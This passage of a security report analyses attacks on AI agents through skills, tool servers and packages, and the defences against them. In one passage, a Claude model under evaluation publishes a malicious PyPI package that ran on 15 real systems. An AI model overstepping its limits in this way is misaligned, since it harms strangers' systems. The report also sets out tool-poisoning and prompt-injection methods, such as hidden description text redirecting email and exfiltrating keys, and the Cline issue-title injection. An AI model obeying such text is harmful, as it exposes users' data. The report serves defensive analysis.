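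ClawScan labelled 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these (73%) and SkillSpector only 14. No scanner had flagged 50 of them, which ClawScan labelled malicious because of other information, such as who had published them. The 73% doesn't measure how many malicious skills VirusTotal catches, because ClawScan received VirusTotal's results before labelling the skills, and no person confirmed the labels in the published data. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, say they measured agreement, not accuracy.

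### A test with known answers

Measuring accuracy requires skills already known to be malicious or harmless. *MalSkillBench* contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Guo and colleagues manually reviewed the 703 malicious skills collected from the wild and took 27 more from the test files of existing scanners. They generated the other 3,214 with a language model that no longer refused harmful requests, basing them on real malicious packages and known prompt injections.

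They then ran each generated skill in a sealed test environment. They gave a coding agent an ordinary request that should trigger the skill, while monitoring software recorded the files the agent opened, the programs it started and the connections it made. A second model judged whether the intended behaviour had occurred. Of 3,757 skills, 3,214 passed. Attacks in code passed 94.5% of the time and attacks in text 75.8%.

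The verification is weaker for text than for code. Harmful code leaves a record, such as a connection to a particular address, but an attack that changes only what the agent says does not, so the result depends on the second model's judgement. Guo and colleagues also accepted a text attack if the agent noticed it and refused. "Runtime-verified" therefore means that a skill contained a recognisable attack, but not that every text attack succeeded. Two researchers checked a sample of 300 generated skills and agreed that all were malicious.

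The scanners differed enormously on this test:

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Fixed rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | Fixed rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static mode | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 384 |
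| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |

VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 wild skills. The rate was high because most of these skills delivered malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those. It caught only 9.1% of the wild skills that stole passwords and keys. A marketplace operator who judged VirusTotal by the attacks of early 2026 would expect good protection, but that protection could fail when attackers changed their method, as they did when they moved the malware to outside websites.

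The count of four false alarms probably also makes VirusTotal look more accurate than it is, because Guo and colleagues chose the harmless skills from popular ones that had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

### Why scanners built for code miss harmful prose

A code scanner looks for recognisable patterns in a file, such as the fingerprint of known malware or a command that sends passwords over the network. A harmful instruction may contain no such pattern. For example, "Attach the client list to every message" is reasonable in a skill for sharing contacts but amounts to data theft in a skill for chasing late payments, so a scanner has to compare the instruction with the skill's stated purpose.

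The test results fit this explanation. Cisco's scanner in static mode caught 46.9% of attacks in code but only 18.7% of attacks in text. Sentry's static mode caught 5.1% of the attacks that placed one to three harmful sentences in an otherwise normal document. Scanners that used a language model did much better because they could read the instructions and the scripts together. AI-Infra-Guard caught 74.8% of text attacks, and Sentry's full mode caught 97.6%. Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection, but their figure for Sentry contradicts this.

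Prompt injection detectors also failed to reliably distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones. Most are designed to look for text that resembles an attempt to break a chatbot's rules, but every skill consists of instructions to an agent. Attention Tracker flagged all 4,000 harmless skills. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only six of them but caught just 12.9% of the malicious ones. Hidden instructions in tool descriptions are hard to detect for the same reason, since a tool's description is also supposed to guide the model.

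### What false alarms cost

Sentry's full mode looks excellent in a test where half the skills are malicious, because four in five of its alarms are correct. A real marketplace has far fewer malicious skills. ClawScan's labels put the share at 0.3%, or 30 in every 10,000. If Sentry performed as it did in the test, it would produce:

Correct alarms: 30 × 98.4% ≈ 30

False alarms: 9,970 × 23.4% ≈ 2,330

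A reviewer would have to examine nearly 80 harmless skills for each malicious one. VirusTotal would raise about ten false alarms on the same 10,000 skills, but it would catch between 6 and 26 of the 30 malicious ones, depending on how closely the attacks resembled those of early 2026.

If the marketplace blocked every flagged skill, it would shut out almost a quarter of its honest publishers. If it only showed warnings, users would see them so often that many would stop reading them. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed alerts from their own tools. Human review is slow at this scale. ClawScan labelled 25,504 skills suspicious, meaning that a person should look at them before trusting them. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 4,250 hours, or roughly two years for one full-time reviewer, while publishers kept uploading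 new skills.

Koc and colleagues consider running each skill in a sealed environment the most accurate check, but costly for a whole registry. The cost may be manageable. Guo and colleagues limited each run to six minutes, and at that rate a hundred machines could test all 67,453 skills in about three days, though running the model would add to the cost. The harder problem is that a test run shows only how a skill responds to one request on one day. It could not have shown what money-radar would recommend after its publisher next edited the list.

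## Tool descriptions that carry hidden instructions

Tool servers can also carry hostile instructions in their tool descriptions, which can reach the model before it calls any of the server's tools. Most of the evidence on this attack, called tool poisoning, comes from experiments in which researchers write a poisoned description themselves and count how often agents follow its instructions.

### How one server's text affects another's tools

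When a harness connects to a tool server, it copies the descriptions of the server's tools into the model's input, often before the user has asked for anything. The model needs this information in some form to choose a tool. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model treats the descriptions as trusted context. The Model Context Protocol doesn't limit a description's length or content.

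Gaire and colleagues describe how a harness connected to several servers merges their tools into a single list. The model reads the whole list as one text, so a description from one server can refer to another server's tool. Loading descriptions only when the model needs them, as Claude Code can, reduces this exposure but doesn't remove it, because each server's general instructions still load at the start.

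Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) demonstrated this attack on the code editor Cursor. The researchers built a tool that added two numbers, and in its description they hid instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. Cursor's agent followed the instructions. The user had to approve the call, but the approval window hid most of the inputs, including a stolen login key.

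In a second experiment, they connected the same kind of calculator alongside a trusted email server. The calculator's description claimed that all email had to go to a different address. Cursor's agent sent every message to that address, even when the user had named another recipient. The email server worked as intended, and the agent never needed to call the calculator.

Unlike the altered postmark-mcp server, this attack leaves evidence in the agent's log, because the wrong address appears in the model's tool call. An investigator who saw only the call might think the model made up the address, so the log also needs to include the tool descriptions the model had read.

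### Results on models from 2026

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026. They connected each agent to a malicious server and to an honest one with tools for handling files and making web requests. They put a secret in a shared folder and gave the agent an ordinary request. They counted an attack as successful if the agent read a planted file as the attacker wanted, made a tool call containing the secret or the attacker's web address, or contacted a server that stood in for the attacker's.

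They repeated the test with 45 attacks and 12 ways of building the agent, which made 9,720 combinations. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid runs, but the models differed enormously. In this selection, the first five models date from 2026 and the last two are older:

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
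| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still went on to make the harmful call. A warning in the agent's reply therefore doesn't prove that the attack failed.

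The secret reached the attacker's stand-in server in 255 runs, or 2.8% of the valid ones. This figure understates the danger because in 1,067 other runs the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but was built not to send anything further. A real attacker's server would not have that restriction.

The low rates for the newest models may also understate the risk. Shaikh and Montaruli took their attacks from published techniques, and a model may have seen similar examples in training. An attacker who used new wording might succeed more often.

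Eleven of the 12 setups used a framework, a library from which developers build a harness, and the twelfth connected directly to the model. None of the frameworks inspected descriptions for hostile text. Attacks on eight of them succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time, close to the 25.3% for the direct connection. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name and 14 of the attacks reused an existing tool's name. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed.

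Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that all the resistance they observed came from the models, but their figures suggest that the harness also matters. AG2 and Pydantic AI blocked attacks, even if by accident. For Llama 4 Maverick, the attack success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points among the nine setups whose average success rates were similar.

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested different models in the same harness. Its benchmark covers 25 types of attack, two of which match the attacks described here. In "parameter poisoning", a tool description causes the model to change details that the user gave, such as a recipient. This never worked on Claude Opus 4.7, but it worked in 66.7% of runs on GPT-5.5 and every run on Gemini 3.1. In "dependency injection", a description causes the model to call another tool first for no good reason. This worked in 40% of runs on Opus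 4.7 and 80% on both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1.

Each of these rates comes from only 15 runs, but the difference for Opus 4.7 is plausible because a changed recipient contradicts the user's request, while an extra call can look like a normal part of the task.

Some attacks don't depend on persuasive wording. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools that web pages offer to visiting agents. Attacks that needed only the malicious tool's presence succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 59% on average for attacks that relied on how a description was worded.

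### MCPTox and the older scores

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the first large benchmark for tool poisoning, used models that are now old. The researchers collected 353 tools from 45 real servers and wrote poisoned tools to place beside them. The abstract gives 1,348 test cases, but the paper's breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497. *MCPTox* tested 16 models in 20 settings, because four could run with or without a reasoning mode.

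For each case, the researchers put the poisoned description in the model's standing instructions, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool calls it wrote. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failed attack, although that call could also do harm in real use. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of valid outputs, so it measures how often a model wrote the malicious call, not whether any data left the machine.

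Attack success rates ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, with an average of 36.5%. Attacks that changed the details of a tool call the user wanted succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that these changes are harder to notice because the call itself still matches the request.

Two findings from the 2025 test no longer hold for every model. The first was that every model openly refused in less than 3% of cases. In the July 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 223 of its 530 runs (42%). The second was that more capable models were often easier to attack. For example, turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a later benchmark that also used older models, reports the same pattern. The five most capable models it tested obeyed in more than 89% of cases, while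 attacks on weaker models sometimes failed because the models couldn't follow the attacker's instructions.

By July 2026, whether newer models resisted hidden instructions better than older ones depended on the vendor. Anthropic's newest models resisted far better than its previous ones, but attacks succeeded about twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2 (43.7% against 21.6%). Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much effort each vendor puts into safety training.

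Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in the 2026 test. Much of that gap probably comes from how the tests defined success, since MCPTox required the model only to write a harmful call, while the later test required a working agent to send it. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well each model completed ordinary tasks without an attack, so some of the resistance they recorded may come from models that were bad at using tools.

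### Vulnerable servers and malicious servers

These success rates show how agents behave once a poisoned description reaches them, but not how common such descriptions are. The 45 servers in MCPTox were legitimate, and the researchers added the malicious tools.

Counts of real servers often cover vulnerable servers rather than malicious ones. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote tool servers in which 40.55%, or about 3,230, required no authentication. Open access makes a server vulnerable if it offers private data or powerful actions, but a public weather service may need no login. The figure doesn't measure how many servers were built to deceive their users.

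Shaikh and Montaruli use the figure to argue that an agent could realistically have a malicious server connected alongside honest ones. The figure is weak evidence for this, because a missing login on an honest server puts the operator's data at risk, while a poisoned server can attack everyone who uses it even if it requires a login. Malicious packages such as postmark-mcp are better evidence that attackers publish tool servers, although postmark-mcp did its harm through code.

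### Did the model fail, or the component?

Suppose the owner of the design studio adds a calendar server whose description contains an instruction to send all invoices to a new address. The model follows the instruction and sends a client's invoice to a stranger. Investigators could explain this in two ways.

One explanation is that the model followed instructions in text it should have treated as data. The calendar's author has no authority over the studio's invoices. The programmer Simon Willison makes a similar point about prompt injection in general. He writes that language models will trust anything that can send them convincing text. Chu traces every attack on an agent's tools in the surveyed research to "principal trust inversion", meaning that the attack gives somebody else's text the authority of the principal, the person the agent is supposed to serve.

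The other explanation is that the component failed because its author built it to deceive, and the harness treated its text like any honest description. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) supports the part about the harness, because it classifies tool poisoning as a weakness of the client, the part of the host application that connects to servers. It rates client weaknesses as the most severe.

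Asking which single change would have stopped the attack doesn't show which cause an investigator should name first, because both explanations pass that test. A better model probably would have stopped it, since on the same set of attacks Nova Pro failed in about half its runs and Claude Fable 5 in fewer than one in 200. Removing the calendar server would certainly have stopped it. A harness that prevented calendar text from influencing email would have stopped it too.

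The test is more useful when a tool's description is deliberately misleading, as in the earlier example of an email tool that secretly forwards copies. Even a flawless model would call that tool, so only changing the component, or the process that let it in, would prevent the harm.

The invoice case is different because the model had enough information to be suspicious. The owner had named a recipient, and a calendar tool should have no role in changing it. This can fairly be called a model error, but that doesn't make the calendar tool's author less responsible. The malicious server is better identified as the root cause, since it would remain a threat to every other user even if the studio changed models.

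A model cannot treat tool descriptions purely as data, because it has to follow some of the instructions in them, such as a required date format, for the tool to work. A workable rule would be for the model to follow a description's instructions only about how to call its own tool. Some cases would still be difficult, because one tool may need another to run first.

Software makers disagree about who should enforce such a rule. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, and all five were rejected:

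- The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol's software kit replied that the application hosting the agent should protect users from later changes by reviewing tool calls.
- LangChain, which received two of the reports, said that its library should pass descriptions on unchanged and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation".
- Microsoft said that its AutoGen framework documents tool servers as trusted, so an attacker would already need to control one.
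- deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expected users to vet servers themselves but agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no layer accepts responsibility for an agent's security. But in their replies, Microsoft and deepset assign it to the people who choose the servers. None of the reports concerned a model, so the replies don't show what a model vendor would have said.

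### Defences and their measured effects

Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full description of each tool and marking the parts that the model reads. In its demonstration, this would have made the hidden instruction visible, and showing the full inputs of each call would have revealed the stolen key. Invariant Labs didn't measure how many users would notice either. The ten public servers that Shaikh and Montaruli used to test a scanner had about 125 descriptions in total, which is a lot to read, so the studio's owner might approve them all without reading them.

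A harness can also store a hash of each description when the user approves it and ask for approval again if the hash changes. Like any check on descriptions, this misses changes made only in the code, such as the one in postmark-mcp. It also misses descriptions that were malicious when first approved, and legitimate updates to a description would trigger new approval requests. Both Invariant Labs and Shaikh and Montaruli recommend hashing, but neither measured how many attacks it stops.

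Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simple scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of the 125 harmless descriptions. Six of the wrongly flagged descriptions contained legitimate instructions to use another tool on the same server. The scanner missed attacks written in other languages, phrased as company policy, or placed in a tool's results.

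Using a model as the scanner didn't solve the problem. Birhan and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check users' requests, tool descriptions and tool results for four models. Across eight types of attack, this cut the average success rate from 80.6% to 41.2%. But for the two types that work through descriptions, it made almost no difference:

| Attack | Successes without scanning | Successes with scanning |
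|---|---|---|
| Dependency injection | 15 of 20 runs | 14 of 20 runs |
| Parameter poisoning | 11 of 20 runs | 12 of 20 runs |

These samples are small, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Attackers can also split the instruction across several tool descriptions. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) mentions one such attack, ShareLock, which would be harder to detect for a scanner that reads descriptions one at a time.

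Separating trusted from untrusted text has had larger effects. One method, information-flow control, labels each piece of text by its source and limits the actions that untrusted text can influence. *A2M* (2026) reports that, in a test on the model GLM-4.6, this method reduced the success rates of three kinds of attack from 65.9% to 20.6%, from 64.3% to 22.9% and from 92.9% to 11.1%. A fourth attack wasted computing by making the agent read 46.5 times as much text as normal. With the control in place, the agent still read 10 times as much.

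These results come from a single model, and between a tenth and a quarter of attacks of the first three kinds still succeeded. Stricter limits would probably stop more attacks but would also block some legitimate work, because an agent often needs to act on text from outside.

Another approach is to replace the supplier's description with one generated automatically from the tool's code, as in the TRUSTDESC proposal described in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). An instruction about invoices would then disappear from the calendar's description unless something in the code led the generator to include it. This should also correct some false descriptions, such as one that omits an added BCC. But it requires access to the code, which the operator of a remote server can keep private or change after the description is written.

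## Cline: an AI agent upstream of a compromised package

On 17 February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, 2.3.0, on npm. Cline is an open-source AI coding agent that developers run as an editor extension or from the command line, and its makers had recently announced five million installs. The unauthorised version also installed OpenClaw, the agent whose skill marketplace had filled with malware a few weeks earlier. The attack reached Cline's users through the code route, but it probably began with a different AI agent, which Cline's developers had set up to answer bug reports.

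### An agent that took text from anyone

Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, where anyone can open an issue to report a bug or make a request. On 21 December 2025 the developers added a workflow, a job that GitHub runs automatically in response to events in a repository. Whenever someone opened an issue, the workflow started Claude to analyse it and write a first response.

The security researcher Adnan Khan explains the danger in *Clinejection* (2026). Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow, the harness copied the issue's title into the model's instructions, and the model could run shell commands. A stranger could therefore write a title that led Claude to run the stranger's code. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository with Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used. Claude complied every time, although Khan doesn't say how many times he tried.

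The workflow's own permissions let it read the code and write on issues, but not change the code or publish a release. However, GitHub keeps a cache of files to speed up later jobs, and workflows on a repository's main branch share it. Code running in the bug-report job could leave altered files in the cache for the job that built Cline's nightly test versions and held the credentials for publishing them. A month earlier, GitHub had changed its rules for clearing the cache, which made this kind of tampering much easier.

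The credentials for test versions were as powerful as those for full releases. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a publishing token to the publisher, so one token covers all of that publisher's extensions. On npm a token can cover a single package, but Cline published its test versions and full releases under the same package name.

### Unanswered reports and the wrong token

Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, and received only an automatic ticket number. *Cline*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes several earlier reports to Cline, from May 2025, that nobody seemed to be reading. One of the reported flaws was still there more than 90 days later.

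Khan published his findings on 9 February. Cline's own account, Saoud Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), says the team removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the two extension marketplaces. He told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token.

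Someone at Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The team then checked a management page on npm, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, a person outside Cline used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the altered one as deprecated seven minutes later, so the exposure lasted about eight hours. The attacker left the program itself unchanged from the previous release and edited only a settings file, raising the version number and adding a script that installed OpenClaw.

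The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, according to The Hacker News. As with postmark-mcp, this isn't a count of affected people. Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the script ran on some real machines. A researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, rated the impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service.

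An agent that can run commands and use its owner's accounts is a risk on the machine of someone who doesn't know it is there, so Rizwan is too generous in writing that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". The attacker could have used the same token to install a password stealer. Nobody has explained why the attacker chose OpenClaw.

### Which links Cline confirmed

Several accounts tell the story as one continuous attack, from a planted issue title to the release on npm. Cline has confirmed the beginning and the end, but parts of the middle are inferences:

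| Link in the chain | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could get Claude to run commands in the workflow | 21 December to 9 February | Rizwan confirms it; Khan reproduced it on a copy |
| Somebody tampered with the shared cache | 31 January to 3 February | Khan infers it from unusual failures in the nightly jobs |
| The tampering began with an injected issue | Unknown | Khan calls it the most obvious path but "unclear" |
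| An outsider obtained the npm token | By 17 February, perhaps by 10 February | Rizwan confirms the compromise but not the method; the earlier date rests on the anonymous email |
| Cline deleted the wrong token | 9 February | Rizwan confirms it |
| An outsider published version 2.3.0 with that token | 17 February | Rizwan confirms it |
| The person who tampered with the cache also published the release | 17 February | Khan presumes it |

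Rizwan describes how an attacker could have taken the credentials but doesn't say that this attacker did. The Hacker News wrote that "this is exactly what happened". The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" the workflow.

The inference is reasonable. The failures in the nightly jobs showed a trace typical of an attack tool that Khan had released, and the anonymous email arrived a week later. Cline told Khan on 10 February that it was reviewing past workflow activity, which might have shown whether a planted issue had reached Claude, but Rizwan reports no finding on that point. If the token leaked another way, Claude played no part in the release.

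### What removing each cause would have changed

If the inferred route is correct, five causes contributed. How much the outcome would have changed without just one of them depends on which one.

The earliest is that the model followed injected text. If Claude had treated the issue's title only as material to sort, the attack would have failed, at least on that attempt. But an attacker can open another issue with different wording at almost no cost. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test of poisoned tool descriptions, attacks on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 1.5% of the time. If the same rate applied here and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be:

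1 − 0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 53%

The real rate for issue titles could be higher or lower, but even a model that resists nearly every attack would be weak protection for a job that anyone can start.

The workflow also had more permissions than it needed. Khan recommended limiting Claude to reading files and running a few commands for handling issues. With that limit, a successful injection might have produced a rude or misleading reply, but it couldn't have run the attacker's code, whatever the model did. Rizwan accepts the point and compares the original design to giving every GitHub user shell access. Keeping the shared cache out of the release jobs would have contained the attack too. In June 2026 GitHub restricted the ability of less trusted workflows to alter the cache, which closes this path for other projects.

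Cline's handling of its credentials gave the attacker two more advantages. If the test versions had used a separate package name and a token limited to it, the stolen token couldn't have published a full release. If Cline had deleted the right token on 9 February, the release of 17 February would have failed however the attacker had obtained the token. A faster attacker would still have succeeded, since the token may have been stolen several days before 9 February. If Cline had acted on Khan's report of 1 January, it would have closed the hole 30 days before the first suspicious failures.

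npm, for its part, accepted the release because the token was valid. Requiring a maintainer to approve each release would have prevented the outcome, provided that the maintainer noticed that nobody at Cline had made this one. GitHub, which owns npm, introduced such a step in May 2026 under the name staged publishing. It is optional, but GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) sets January 2027 as the target for ending direct publishing with tokens that skip two-factor authentication.

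Turning off automatic updates would have done the least to prevent the attack. It would have reduced the number of affected machines, but anyone who installed Cline for the first time during those eight hours would still have received version 2.3.0. Nobody has published how many of the 4,000 downloads were automatic.

A delay before installing new releases would have worked better, because Cline replaced the altered version the same day. Since July 2026, GitHub's update service, Dependabot, has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) describes a similar control for companies, which also covers packages that coding agents fetch. Such delays work only if somebody discovers the problem in the meantime.

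Another change restricts install scripts, the mechanism this attacker used. According to The Hacker News' *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk* (2026), npm no longer runs a dependency's install scripts unless the user has approved them. An attacker could still put the harmful code in the program itself, so that it runs when the user starts the program.

The surviving token is the best-documented cause of the release on 17 February. The workflow's design is probably the better choice of root cause, because even if the token had been correctly revoked, the same workflow could have exposed its replacement. Treating the model as the root cause would suggest switching to a more resistant version of Claude, which would have left both problems in place. Cline removed its AI bug-report workflows, stopped using the cache in release jobs and now tests whether revoked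 credentials have stopped working.

### Trusted publishing

Cline also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing, which ties the right to publish to a particular automated build. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) introduced the feature in July 2025, more than six months before the attack. It works in four steps:

1. The maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow file may publish the package.
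2. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token.
3. npm compares the token with the maintainer's settings and exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
4. The workflow publishes the package, normally with a provenance attestation, which is a signed record of where the package was built and from what source.

Under this system, a credential stolen in early February would not have worked on 17 February. Endor Labs' researcher added that maintainers should also disable publishing with ordinary tokens, since a forgotten token would otherwise still work.

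Trusted publishing would not necessarily have stopped the whole attack. In the attack Khan described, the attacker's code runs inside the job that publishes the nightly versions. That job could get a short-lived credential, so the attacker's code could use one to publish a malicious release immediately. Cline's decision to stop using the cache in release jobs therefore matters as much as the new credentials.

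Attackers have since shown this limit in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* reports that on 1 June 2026 someone published, within 72 seconds, malicious versions of 32 packages in an official Red Hat scope on npm. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker used a maintainer's account to add a fake release workflow to temporary branches (side copies of the code). npm accepted the releases, which carried valid provenance.

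A tool server called dforge-mcp suffered a similar attack on 9 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, an attacker who could already change the project's main branch rewrote its release workflow and published a version that gave them remote control of users' machines. That version remained the latest for about 35 minutes. The harmful code ran when the server started, not during installation, so npm's new restriction on install scripts would not have stopped it. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, observed that provenance shows where a package was built but not whether its source code is trustworthy.

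### The npm flaw disclosed in October 2026

In those two attacks, npm identified the right repository, but somebody had tampered with its contents. Bloom Security found a case in which npm could trust the wrong repository. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes Bloom researcher Golan Myers, who compared the system to a lock that "checks the address on the door" and not who owns the house.

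The address here is the repository's full name, in the form "owner/repository". GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm ignored the number until the repository had published the package once. If a maintainer set up trusted publishing and then renamed, transferred or deleted the repository before that first release, the old name could become available. A stranger who claimed it could publish new versions of the maintainer's package without stealing any credential, and those releases would carry valid provenance naming the stranger's repository.

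Bloom tested the attack from start to finish on its own package. It counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million combined monthly downloads. That averages roughly 670 each, so most were probably obscure. Myers told Help Net Security that nobody knows whether an attacker had used the flaw (*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026). Cline's package was probably safe because Cline had been publishing from its own repository since version 2.4.0.

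Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub stopped replying after 8 July, despite six further messages. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing setting now expires after 48 hours unless the workflow completes a release, and that first release binds the setting to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't say in its statement whether it also bound settings used before the change. Bloom says npm's equivalent arrangement with GitLab, a competing code host, has the same weakness.

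GitHub already knew that a new owner of a recycled name might gain access to the old owner's cloud resources. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) had announced permanent numbers in the identities that its workflows present to cloud providers such as Amazon, to prevent this. npm had the same kind of gap for another five months.

Bloom argues that AI agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install packages without anyone reviewing them. From monitoring data at dozens of organisations, it estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, gives some of the figures behind these estimates. A typical computer runs three agents, each installing between 0.3 and 1.2 packages a day, or 27 to 108 packages in total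 over a 30-day month. For developer machines, Adebayo gives a rate of two to three direct installations a day, or 60 to 90 a month. This is consistent with the estimate of 350 only if the rate is per agent and the machine runs about five agents.

Bloom monitors and blocks its customers' agents, so it benefits if companies worry about these numbers. The numbers come from its own monitoring and measure how often agents install packages, not how often those packages are malicious.

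### A package published by a model under test

In Cline's case, an outsider probably used an agent to compromise a package, but an agent can also publish a harmful package itself. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious package on PyPI, and that the package ran on 15 systems.

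For the owners of those systems, this was an ordinary bad dependency. The harm came through the code route, and it did not matter to them whether a person or a model had written the package. If they used their own AI agents, a better model would have helped only if it had examined the package before installing it.

Anthropic had different problems to correct. The evaluation should not have allowed a model to publish harmful code on a public registry, and blocking the connection would have kept the package off PyPI whatever the model decided. The model's responsibility is harder to judge. Publishing malware where strangers can install it is a serious error if the model could tell that the registry was real. If everything in its input indicated a closed exercise, more of the fault lies with the people who set up the test. Investigators would need the model's instructions and a log of its actions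 to determine which was the case, and the owners of the 15 systems would have had neither.

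## Microsoft Agent Framework and LiteLLM: credentials stolen through agent libraries

On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions (1.26.1 and 1.26.2) of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents, on the Python registry PyPI. Developers use the toolkit to build a harness, so its code runs whenever the finished agent calls a tool. The malicious versions contained code that could steal passwords and keys even when no agent was running. The security company OX put the package's downloads at 192,534 a month, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*.

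### A stealer that started with Python

Every time Python starts, it reads certain small settings files that list where to find packages' parts, and a line in one of these files can also run code. The attacker added such a file to agent-framework, so the stealer ran whenever any program started Python in the affected environment, even if that program never used the toolkit. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports a warning from the security company JFrog that the usual uninstall command also starts Python, so a developer who tried to remove the package would run the stealer again.

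Agents built with the toolkit kept working because both versions still installed Microsoft's genuine core package. If the design studio's invoice assistant had used agent-framework, it would have sent the invoices correctly and logged nothing unusual. Unlike the altered postmark-mcp server, these versions could do harm without anyone sending an email.

The stealer searched environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts, where developers often keep keys) for names containing words such as TOKEN or SECRET. It also read the environment variables of up to 300 other running programs and copied files with login details for Azure, npm, Git, Docker and Hugging Face.

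The stealer also tried to obtain new credentials. A program running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can request a short-lived token that proves its identity, so developers don't have to store a password. The stealer made such requests from inside the victim's environment. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system able to request tokens is itself a credential. StepSecurity found no confirmation that any service had issued a token, and JFrog found that one of the requests was malformed and would have failed. If a request did succeed, changing the stored passwords would not cancel the new token.

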